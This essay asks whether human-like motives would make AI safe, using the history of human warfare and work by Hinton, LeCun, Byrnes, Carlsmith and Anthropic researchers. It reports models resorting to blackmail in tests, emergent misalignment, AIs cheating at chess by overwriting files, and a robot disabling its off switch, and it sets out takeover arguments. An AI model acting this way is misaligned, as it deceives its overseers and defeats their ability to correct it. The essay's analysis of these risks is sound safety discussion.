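# Violence between human groups and the hope that human-like AI would be safe

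## What does human violence have to do with the safety of AI?

Intergroup violence is violence against people because they belong to another group. It includes war, conquest, genocide and forced displacement, and it has recurred throughout the history of every inhabited continent. It matters to AI safety because some researchers hope that a human-like AI would live peacefully with us. "Human-like" here means having motives that work the way sympathy, loyalty or the wish for approval works in a person, rather than just fluent speech or human-level ability.

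People already have those motives. Hunger, sympathy, status-seeking and loyalty are common to the species before culture and circumstance shape them; they are humanity's shared evolved motivations. Groups of people who had all of them have still conquered, expelled and exterminated one another. The argument against the hope is short:

1. If human-like motives were enough for peaceful coexistence, human groups would coexist peacefully, since people have those motives more fully than any AI would.
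2. Human groups have repeatedly failed to coexist peacefully.
3. So human-like motives are not enough for peaceful coexistence.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone disputes that human groups have failed to keep the peace. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) note in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that people who know the moral norms still turn to coercion and violence when the incentives favour it, so ignorance of right and wrong doesn't explain these failures.

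The opening conditional is easier to attack, particularly the phrase "more fully", because having more of the human motives may not be an advantage. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, proposes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* to start from sympathy and the desire for approval, and to leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. Such an AI would be less human than a person and might be safer, depending on what causes intergroup violence. Leaving out malice should help a great deal if the violence comes mostly from malice, but if loyalty and sympathy for one's own side also contribute, part of the problem would remain.

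### Sufficient, helpful, necessary

People who argue about human-like AI often confuse three claims. The first is that human-like motives are sufficient for safety, so any AI that had them would be safe. The second, more modest claim is that such motives make a peaceful outcome more likely than other motives would. The third is that they are necessary for safety, so no AI without them could be safe.

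If human-like motives were sufficient for peaceful coexistence, everyone who had them would coexist peacefully, so a single war between humans refutes that claim. Wars between humans cannot refute the claim that such motives are necessary for peace, because everyone in them has human motives. Refuting it would take a party that lacks human-like motives and keeps the peace anyway. A third claim is that human-like motives make peaceful coexistence more likely, other conditions being equal. Examples of massacres, however many, cannot refute this claim because it compares probabilities. Testing it requires evidence of how often violence occurs and under what conditions.

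Violence between human groups shows that human-like motives do not guarantee safety, but it does not show whether those motives are necessary or helpful. Similarly, a belted driver's death in a crash proves that seat belts do not guarantee survival, but it has no bearing on whether belts are necessary, and measuring whether they help requires the death rates of both belted and unbelted drivers. Human history resembles a country where everyone wears a belt. Historians can estimate how often groups with human motives turn on each other, and in what circumstances, but they have no comparison group of equally capable beings with different motives. Evidence that human-like motives are safer than the alternatives has to come partly from outside human history.

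Almost nobody claims that human-like motives would be sufficient to prevent every disaster. The claim worth debating is that they would make disaster so unlikely that people could do without other safeguards. That depends on both the yearly risk and the number of years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stronger group has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a weaker one each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one attack in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is still nearly 10 per cent. Relations that are peaceful in almost every year can therefore be far too dangerous if one failure would be permanent.

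Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. This is a claim about what is possible, so past wars don't refute it, however many there were. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals. In the essay "An even deeper atheism", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even if this inheritance is necessary, it may not be sufficient, since Stalin had a human heart as well. Carlsmith observes that people share bodies, genes and much of their mental architecture, yet still rely on checks and balances so that they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with total power.

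Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI could have quite alien motives and still be safe, provided that it reliably rejects certain actions, such as seizing power, in the situations it actually meets. The paper compares such an AI to image-recognition software, which may be reliable enough for practical use even though doctored pictures that would not deceive a person can fool it. But Carlsmith concedes that people find it harder to predict how unfamiliar motives will apply in a new situation. That is a reason to think human-like motives help, even if safety does not require them.

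Francis Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that living things compete and protect themselves because natural selection eliminated those that did not, whereas language models produce outputs for others and have no such drives. If this is correct, AI does not need human-like motives, and giving it the full human set could introduce the drive to dominate that people fear. The record of human violence cannot refute this view and fits it fairly well.

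### Conquest, ethnic cleansing and genocide

Groups can fail to coexist in different ways. In a conquest, one group seizes another's territory or government by force, then stays and rules. The conquered population may remain, as in England after 1066, when the Normans took over landholding, law and church offices but left most of the English where they were.

Ethnic cleansing is the forced removal of a group from a territory. The term came into use in the 1990s, during the wars that followed the breakup of Yugoslavia. In 1993, a United Nations commission of experts described it as using force or intimidation to remove people of given groups and make an area ethnically homogeneous. *Ethnic Cleansing*, from the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, records that the commission's final report in 1994 stressed that it was a purposeful policy of one ethnic or religious group. International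 law does not treat ethnic cleansing as a separate crime, though the US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that it may amount to genocide.

Genocide does have a legal definition. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer, coined the word in 1944, and in 1948 the UN General Assembly approved the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. Article II lists five acts:

- killing members of the group;
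- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions calculated to destroy all or part of it physically;
- taking measures meant to stop its members from having children;
- removing its children by force and handing them over to another group.

An act on this list is genocide only if its perpetrators intend to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The definition excludes political groups, and the United Nations' fact sheet on the Convention (2023) describes this exclusion as a compromise among the states that drafted it. The intent must be to destroy the group physically. According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, intending to destroy its culture or disperse its members is not enough, and if the target is only part of a group, that part must be substantial.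 The Convention does not require any particular motive. Perpetrators may want land, revenge or safety from an imagined threat.

Intent is the hardest element of genocide to prove. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found overwhelming evidence of massive killings throughout Bosnia and Herzegovina. It ruled that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but it was not convinced that the killers elsewhere specifically intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group (UN News, 2007). Those other killings might still be war crimes or crimes against humanity.

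Historians often use the word "genocide" more broadly than courts do. Lemkin applied it to colonial cases outside Europe, and *Genocide: the war of words*, from Global Challenges, describes how courts settled on a restricted reading while historians and social scientists carried on their own research. A historian may therefore call an event genocide even if a court would find no proof of intent.

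The argument about AI depends little on how the violence is labelled. A group with human motives that conquers or expels another is already a counterexample to the claim that human motives are sufficient for safety, whether or not the group meant to destroy anyone. The distinctions matter more for what the weaker side can expect. A conquered people may survive under foreign rule, but an expelled people needs somewhere to go, and there would be nowhere to go if an AI took over the whole planet.

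### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users do not want. *AI's goals may not match ours* distinguishes aligning present-day systems, which is largely a matter of controlling visible behaviour, from aligning systems smarter than people. If people can no longer check an AI's work, and perhaps cannot control it, they depend on what it values. Some models have already misbehaved in tests. Sornette and colleagues cite experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which researchers used simulated scenarios to give language models conflicting goals or threaten their continued operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage.

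The argument that a much more capable AI might displace people starts from the premise that nearly all large goals are easier to reach with more energy, more computing hardware and nobody able to switch the AI off. People now control the energy, the hardware and the off switch, so an AI that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to take control of them, almost whatever its final goal and even without ill will. If it also planned, persuaded and coordinated better than people, they might be unable to take back control. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this to the conquests in which small, well-organised forces brought down much larger societies.

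Several steps in that case are disputable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that danger does not require malice, but denies that resources and self-protection are useful to every system in every setting. Even where they are useful, someone who predicts extinction must still explain how the AI's behaviour would cause serious harm, why the barriers against it would fail, and why people could not recover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds that the classic arguments depend on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. An AI that might fail has to weigh the risks of trying, much as a state does before it starts a war.

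A reader of Carlsmith's essay on human values raised a different doubt, arguing that the arrival of powerful newcomers with other values cannot be bad in itself. Ordinary population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own and shrinks everyone's share of power, yet it does not seem to leave people worse off. The reader made exceptions for AIs that were warlike, that stood outside human culture, or that formed a natural coalition against people. Those exceptions describe two hostile groups, which is the situation we can learn most about from human history.

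### Why cases within one species

People discussing AI risk often point to what humans have done to other species. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, and people keep shrinking the habitats of the surviving great apes. Miller uses human dominance over other animals as a warning about any gap in intelligence, and the comparison works well enough for that purpose.

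The history of humans with chimpanzees and Neanderthals is a much weaker test of human-like motives, because the two sides differed in more than ability. Chimpanzees do not have human motives, and Neanderthals may have had somewhat different ones. Someone who trusts human-like AI can reply that coexistence failed because the two sides were too different, and that an AI with motives close to ours could coexist with us. This reply is hard to rebut because nobody can now measure what Neanderthals wanted.

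That explanation mostly doesn't apply when one human group destroys another. Both sides have the same evolved psychology, so sympathy between them ought to come as easily as it ever does. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that empathy arose because our ancestors used their own brains as a template for predicting others. We wince when a stranger drops a rock on their toe because their brain works roughly as ours does. If this guess is right, empathy should come most easily between two humans, and much less easily to an AI that started out with neither toes nor a sense of pain.

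The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, because human groups differ in weapons, numbers, beliefs and laws, and individuals differ in temperament. Culture also matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism with a part in ending most slavery, and doubt that people would have arrived at universal moral concern by just any historical route. A defender of human-like AI might therefore say that the groups that committed atrocities had the right motives but the wrong culture. That may well be true of many of them, but a defender who says this can no longer claim that the motives are enough. Whoever builds a human-like AI would then have to work out what else kept the peaceful groups peaceful, and whether an AI could have it too.

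## Who expects human-like motives to make AI safe, and why?

The best-known proposal to make AI safe with a human-like motive comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Hinton expects any capable AI that acts on its own to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, and he thinks people will fail if they try to dominate it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers instead give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

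A baby can control its mother by crying. Hinton told Zhao (2025) in an interview that evolution shaped mothers to protect their babies, and that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. The baby cannot force her to feed it or persuade her with arguments, but she feeds it because its distress upsets her. An AI with a similar instinct would help people in trouble even if nobody could force it to.

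Hinton accepts that people would no longer be in charge. He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because, as TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him, an assistant is someone you can fire and "you can't fire your mother". But if developers got the maternal instinct slightly wrong, people couldn't fire the result either. Hinton has also warned that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, might manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. Loving mothers manage three-year-olds in much the same way, so even if the instinct worked, it might protect people's lives better than their freedom.

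A very capable AI might also delete its maternal instinct. Hinton's answer in 2025 was that most AI mothers wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die. Similarly, a mother offered a pill that would end her love for her child would refuse it, because she still loves the child when she decides and can foresee that the child would suffer. This is a good argument about an AI that already cares enough and sees the change coming. It doesn't cover an AI that loses the instinct by accident, for example while training its successor, or the exceptions that "most" allows.

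By October 2026, Hinton was publicly asking whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). That month he also described AIs as "alien beings" and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). So Hinton wants developers to build maternal care into AI, along with other safeguards, because he doesn't expect it to appear on its own.

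### Whose children?

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's research on how mothers behave complicates the model. In *Mother Nature* (1999) she argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances. Mothers who were short of food, or had no partner or relatives to help, have sometimes abandoned or killed newborns, usually in the first days, before nursing and closeness had built a strong bond. Parents in early modern Europe left huge numbers of infants at foundling homes, where many died. *Mothers and Others* (2009) connects this to the amount of food and care human children need, which mothers in our evolutionary past could seldom provide alone.

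Maternal care is selective as well as conditional. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of birth and butts other lambs away. Human mothers are less strict, but they do far more for their own children than for other people's, and may fight a stranger to protect their own. An AI with maternal instincts would therefore protect people only if it classed them as its children. It could at least as naturally class the AIs it helped design and train that way.

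The cues behind an instinct can be crude. Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives the example of goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In nature the object is almost always their mother, but goslings without a mother nearby have attached themselves to boots and boxes. Developers of a maternal AI would need a much better cue, one that identified every person, even in situations nobody had foreseen.

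Hinton's idea can survive the fact that care is selective. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert explains that parental care evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, and that the same mechanisms later came to serve friends, allies and even strangers. Developers could also try to leave out the conditions that Hrdy described. But the more they change, the less the mother and baby can serve as evidence, because evolution has never produced a mother who cares unconditionally for eight billion unrelated people.

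### Built-in empathy and deference

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wants something similar but with people still in command. Responding to Hinton in August 2025, LeCun described the maternal proposal as a simplified version of his own "objective-driven" design. Such an AI would predict the results of each possible plan, score those results against its objectives, and carry out the plan that scores best. Users would choose the task, and designers would permanently fix the other objectives. LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as key ones, alongside many simple rules such as not running people over. He compared these fixed objectives to animal instincts.

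A car's sensors can tell fairly well whether the car is about to hit someone. Empathy and submission are much harder to score, because the machine would need an internal measure of what people feel and want. It would learn most of its concepts from experience, so its designers couldn't know beforehand where in its memory the concept of hurt feelings would end up. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* discusses the same problem in human brains. If an acquaintance named Rita implies that you are stupid, your inborn wish for admiration has to react to her remark, even though no gene can contain the concept of Rita. Most of Byrnes's work on AI safety is about how the brain does this and whether programmers could copy it.

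### Byrnes's four rewards

Byrnes describes a hypothetical AI that learns as the human cortex does and acquires its desires through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and comes to favour whatever earns reward. Programmers would write the reward function, which determines what earns reward, and Byrnes considers this their best opportunity to shape the AI's motives. He places the human equivalent in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make pain feel bad and eating feel good when one is hungry.

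Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) attributes much of human social feeling to a single circuit in those regions. The circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | Toward a friend | Toward an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the other's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: the friend's pleasure feels good and the friend's suffering feels bad | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's suffering feels good and the enemy's pleasure feels bad |
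| Reaction to the other's feelings about oneself | Approval Reward: a friend's liking or admiration feels good and a friend's blame feels bad | Provocation Reward: annoying the enemy feels good, so one picks fights |

The circuit needs some signal of what the other person feels, and Byrnes suggests that it comes from overlap between concepts. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares part of its brain activity with "my stomach is getting punched", so watching the punch produces a faint, involuntary cringe. This reaction makes the watcher feel bad if the victim is a friend, but it can make the watcher feel pleased if the victim is a rival. On this account, compassion and cruelty use mostly the same brain machinery, with a switch between them. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has identified the neurons that would do the switching.

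Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering, even when the friend is far away, because merely believing that the friend is in pain feels bad. Byrnes thinks it also accounts for much of the appeal of moral principles, such as the principle that nobody should suffer needlessly. But people can also stop feeling bad by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is fine, or coming to see the sufferer as unimportant, less than a person, or an enemy. Sympathy therefore also gives people a motive to ignore those who suffer. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and part of his explanation is that they enjoy the thought of others admiring their compassion.

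That enjoyment is Approval Reward. It makes people seek status, follow the norms of those they admire, and take pride in being honest or helpful. The people whose approval they want need not be present or even exist. Someone can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and has no reason to brainwash the character into liking them. Byrnes considers this very important because it means a desire for approval can grow into a concern with what sort of person one is, separate from any concern with results.

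Programmers could carry out Byrnes's plan to leave out the two hostile rewards simply by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently on "friend". He thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would be enough for such an AI to resist bullies. A footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a deeper difficulty. If the AI understands other people's feelings by echoing them in its own, removing spite could impair its understanding of spiteful people, so programmers might have to keep a little spite, or include it only during training. A reader of the post predicted that whatever leads a system to form friendships will tend to produce enmities too, and that a more capable system will resist attempts to separate the two. Neither Byrnes nor the reader has an experiment to settle whether they can be separated.

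### Why sympathy is not enough

An AI with Sympathy Reward alone would roughly want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. Byrnes imagines that a powerful one might, without any malice, strap everyone to tables with heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with some substance that feels bliss more efficiently than people do. Sympathy pushes ordinary people slightly in the same direction. It gives them some reason to slip an unhappy friend an antidepressant against the friend's wishes, and Byrnes suspects that it once made lobotomies more appealing.

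People mostly resist that pull, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. A person who takes pride in respecting other people's choices will not drug them into happiness. But an AI that wanted immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wanted approval in the long run would have a reason to alter their minds until they approved. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because an AI that talks to people gets immediate evidence of how it comes across.

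Byrnes hopes that the two rewards would limit each other, and examines this hope through a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist expects the desire for bliss to win out slowly, because an AI that wanted bliss but also respected social norms might nudge the norms, year by year, until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist replies that an AI with a real commitment to people's choices would notice the drift and object. The optimist also argues that since Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were extremely weak, some intermediate strength should influence the AI without dominating it. The pessimist grants most of this, but points out that nobody knows what that strength is.

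The argument about strength is weaker than it looks. If a harmful effect sets in before the useful effect becomes noticeable, no setting between the extremes is both safe and useful. Better evidence for a middle setting is that many people seem to strike a balance, although none of them has had the power of the AI in question.

Byrnes doesn't expect the ingredients he lists to make AI safe by default. He worries both about whom the AI would count as a person and about whether its pride would last when nobody could catch it misbehaving. He currently favours an AI that hates being confused, comes to take pride in honesty as a result, and tells people unwelcome truths about the risks they face, as an argumentative researcher would. He expects even that plan to fail, but prefers it because the others look worse to him.

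### Human-like characters that nobody designed

Hinton, LeCun and Byrnes all assume that someone would have to put human-like motives into an AI deliberately. Three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), think that something of the kind already happens when companies train chatbots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they describe how companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next words in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Representing what a character in a story knows and wants helps the model predict what that character will do, so it learns to produce many different characters, or personas. In the second stage, post-training, the company rewards good answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". According to the persona selection model, post-training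 mostly selects and refines one of the characters that the model could already produce.

The character would then have human traits that nobody asked for. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and tended to reason worse when it did. Human writing contains plenty of panic, and no company has an obvious reason to train for it.

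Better evidence comes from an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the coding exercises taught this. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so a model that in effect inferred a character from its training might infer a malicious one. When the researchers changed the training requests so that users openly asked for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear. The code was essentially the same in both versions, but writing insecure code on request is not evidence of a malicious character. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a separate team found an internal pattern that strongly controlled the effect and was also active when the model read quotations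 from morally dubious characters.

The other main evidence comes from comparing patterns of activity inside several models. Researchers found a direction, which they named the Assistant Axis, that tracks how far a model is behaving as a helpful AI assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant end of this axis made it respond as if it weren't an AI. The same axis exists in models that have had only pre-training, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people, so post-training evidently didn't create the Assistant from nothing.

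The character could still be bad. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have recognisably human causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and regard that as an advantage mainly because people would know what to look for. Fiction also supplies bad examples of AI. When experimenters began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. The three researchers therefore want companies to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They also want the AI to have some traits that few human characters have, including comfort with being switched off, so their safe AI, like Byrnes's, would be a modified version of a human.

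They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons we can't see and could stop doing so. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters to serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

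One test by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can at least affect text outside its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability question, if it lands heads, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply, if it lands tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In tests of this sort, the version with only pre-training typically split about evenly between the options. Marks and colleagues do not think such results favour either extreme. They expect that much heavier post-training could weaken their account, because reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human example, as it has in programs that taught themselves Go. They saw no such weakening during 2025, when companies greatly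 expanded post-training.

### Is AI safer without our motives?

In their 2019 Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador started from the opposite premise and argued that AI would be safe because it lacks one of our motives. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave offspring. But intelligence no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. They note that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight one another for mates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI did not evolve this way, so it can have whatever goals we choose.

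This is close to Heylighen's view of language models. It also roughly fits LeCun's later proposal, in which the machine starts without a wish to rule and designers add empathy and deference.

The usual reply is that power helps with almost any goal, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to Zador and LeCun in an online debate that year, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 point, someone will switch the robot off first with probability *p*, and the robot can disable the switch without losing points. It can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables it. The robot therefore disables the switch whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no survival instinct or interest in rank.

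LeCun answered that no sensible designer would leave out a safeguard. If the designer subtracts *c* points for disabling the switch, the robot expects 1 − *c* from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. This safeguard protects that switch, but a more capable machine would have other ways to stay on, such as hiding a copy of itself or talking its owner out of switching it off. The designer would have to anticipate all of them. By then the debate had moved from whether AI would have a reason to seek power to whether people can write the exceptions correctly. Some systems already find routes their designers didn't intend. Rogelberg cites a March 2025 study in which AIs cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or consulting a separate chess program.

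Zador and LeCun are right that AI need not inherit a love of domination, but Russell's robot shows that lacking one isn't enough to make AI safe. Human-like motives could help if Byrnes is right that instrumental convergence applies to desires about results. A robot that also took pride in obeying its owner would have a reason not to touch its off switch, and that reason might also keep it from avoiding shutdown in ways its designer never thought of.

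### Will AI have human-like motives at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think designers will not get the motives they aim for, whether maternal, obedient or anything else. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that empathy grew out of our ancestors using their own brains to predict other people. They argue that an AI has to build its model of people from scratch, as something unlike itself, and that it can predict someone's pain from a stubbed toe without being bothered by it.

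They compare this to someone who knows only biological arms and concludes that a robot arm must contain blood. Blood supplies a living arm with energy, but a motor can power a robot arm without it. They argue that kindness was likewise one solution to living among other primates, and that it spread to strangers partly because our ancestors were not yet clever enough to work out their alliances by explicit reasoning. An AI could cooperate by calculation alone. They think kindness is more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to predict text and solve artificial problems.

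They also don't think that raising an AI like a child would help. A human upbringing works on a human brain, and another kind of mind would draw other lessons from the same treatment. Even among people, similar methods produce very different values, which is a bad sign for engineers who need the same result every time. They think the problem is solvable in principle, but that solving it would take decades and the chance to try again after failures. An alien AI would not necessarily be dangerous if Carlsmith is right that, to be safe, an AI only has to reject certain actions reliably.

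The persona selection model is the main challenge to this prediction. Human text includes the words of kind people as well as descriptions of them, and a system that has learned to produce a kind character may more readily act through that character than develop alien goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a system can produce a character without sharing its motives, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill. The insecure-code experiments support the persona model for the systems tested so far, because a purely alien agent would have no obvious reason to become more villainous after writing insecure code. They are less informative about future systems whose abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning, because even Marks and colleagues expect that the human character may explain less of those systems' behaviour.

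## Why do groups that want the same things fight?

The case against relying on human-like motives assumes that the two sides in a human war have much the same motives. Genetics supports that assumption indirectly. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin used published surveys to work out how much of humanity's genetic variation lies within populations and how much between them. Novembre (2022) reports in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* that, at a typical place in the genome, 85.4 per cent of the variation was within populations, 8.3 per cent was between populations of the same conventional race, and 6.3 per cent was between races. Later studies, many with far more data, mostly put the share within populations at 80 to 95 per cent. Two people from the same population have only about 15 per cent fewer genetic differences than two people picked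 from anywhere in the world.

Human populations separated recently, by evolutionary standards, and kept interbreeding, so most of their genes have diverged little. Skin colour is an exception. By one estimate, 91 per cent of its variation lies between populations, so it is a very poor guide to other traits.

None of this measures motives. A few genes could still differ a lot between populations, as those for skin colour do. Novembre reports that geneticists disagree about inherited differences in behaviour between groups. Many expect any such differences to be negligible, especially beside the effects of environment, while others think some probably exist. Lewontin accepted in 2003 that the 1972 figures could not rule out a gene that affects behaviour and varies between populations, but added that nobody had ever found one.

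Psychologists have studied motives and values more directly. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* lists seven motives: protecting oneself, avoiding disease, making friends, gaining status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin. The list rests on the assumption that everyone evolved these motives, so the study is not independent proof that everyone has them. The evidence on values is firmer. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three collections of surveys, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated autonomy, competence and their ties to others as highly important. Only conformity values varied roughly as they would if each culture had its own values.

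Countries' values may be growing less alike, though. *Worldwide divergence of values* tracked answers to 40 World Values Survey items and found that national averages spread further apart over time on 27 of them. This is compatible with the large overlap that Fischer and Schwartz found, because values can grow further apart and still overlap.

### Would people still agree on reflection?

Surveys record what people value in ordinary life. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether people would still agree if they had thought their values through and had the power to remake the universe to fit them. This challenges Yudkowsky's argument that even a small error in an AI's values could be ruinous. In familiar situations, slightly wrong values lead to nearly the same actions as the right ones. But a very powerful AI would search far beyond those situations for whatever scored highest by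 its own values, and that could have almost nothing in common with what scored highest by the right ones. Carlsmith points out that the same argument applies to people, because if small differences in values are ruinous, the small differences between two people should be ruinous too.

Carlsmith's best example is two kinds of utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and even read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

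Carlsmith regards the idea that reflection would lead people to agree as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have many conflicting impulses, and small differences in how two people resolve them could lead them to very different conclusions. Carlsmith still thinks that many people would make a reasonably good world if they had total power, and is wary of judging anyone, human or AI, by what they would do as ruler of the universe.

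The reader who compared AI to population growth was thinking of more ordinary circumstances, where the comparison seems right. This is compatible with Carlsmith's worry about unlimited power. Living among people with different values is not in itself a loss. A neighbour with a different idea of the ideal universe does me very little harm as long as neither of us can impose our idea on the other, and I may also benefit from the neighbour's work, such as baking bread.

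Carlsmith also gives a more mundane reason to expect conflict. Much of what people want is for themselves, their families and their communities. Two complete egoists might agree about everything that makes life good, but each would want it for themselves.

### Two kings who wanted Milan

Motives like Bob's and Sally's are agent-relative, meaning they refer to the person who has them. They are easy to miss in a survey. Parents in 62 countries might all say that family comes first, but each would mean their own family.

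In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant illustrates the problem with a joke about two sixteenth-century rulers. Francis I of France pledged that whatever his brother Charles wished, he wished too. "Charles" was the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V, and both wanted Milan and fought several wars over it. Kant was criticising people who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law because everyone has it. He replied that each person desires their own welfare, so if everyone acted on that desire, the result would be the opposite of harmony. Their aims might coincide occasionally, but only by accident.

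Francis and Charles could both have said "I want to rule Milan," but each would have meant himself, so no outcome could fully satisfy both. Making the two men more alike would not have helped, and a duke with the same ambition would have become a third claimant.

Now suppose both had wanted Milan to have whichever ruler would govern it best. That wish doesn't refer to the person who holds it, so two people who share it want the same outcome. They might still argue about who would govern best, and each might be biased in his own favour, but they would be arguing about a fact, which evidence could in principle settle. Having identical motives removes the conflict between people's aims when their goal is impartial, but may create it when their goals are agent-relative.

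Human motives are partly impartial and partly agent-relative. The wish that no child should go hungry is impartial, while hunger, loyalty, love of one's own children and favouritism towards one's own group are agent-relative. Agent-relative motives cause no conflict while there is enough for everyone, since two people who each want their own dinner can both eat. Status is harder to share because one person can't rise in rank without someone else falling.

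In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes had already based a theory of war on motives of this kind. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, he wrote, "they become enemies". He names three main causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, and glory makes them fight over insults to themselves, their family or their nation. "Diffidence", by which he meant distrust, makes them attack for safety.

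Distrust can lead even people who want very little to fight. A farmer who is content with a small plot knows that others might band together to take it. Because some of them enjoy conquest, the farmer can't count on being safe by staying at home, and has a reason to overpower potential attackers before they grow too strong. They have the same reason to overpower the farmer. Hobbes didn't think this made anyone wicked, and wrote that human desires "are in themselves no sin". He thought kings were in the same position because they had no ruler above them, and compared them to gladiators who watched each other with weapons pointed, even in peacetime.

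### Why not divide the prize?

Hobbes's account does not explain why two sides that want the same land fight over it instead of dividing it. War kills people and destroys property, so both would be better off with a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats this as the central puzzle about war and uses a simple model to show how strong the case for a deal is.

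Suppose groups A and B both want land worth 100. If they fight, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it and B has a 30 per cent chance. Each side would also lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting.

- From war, A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.
- From war, B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

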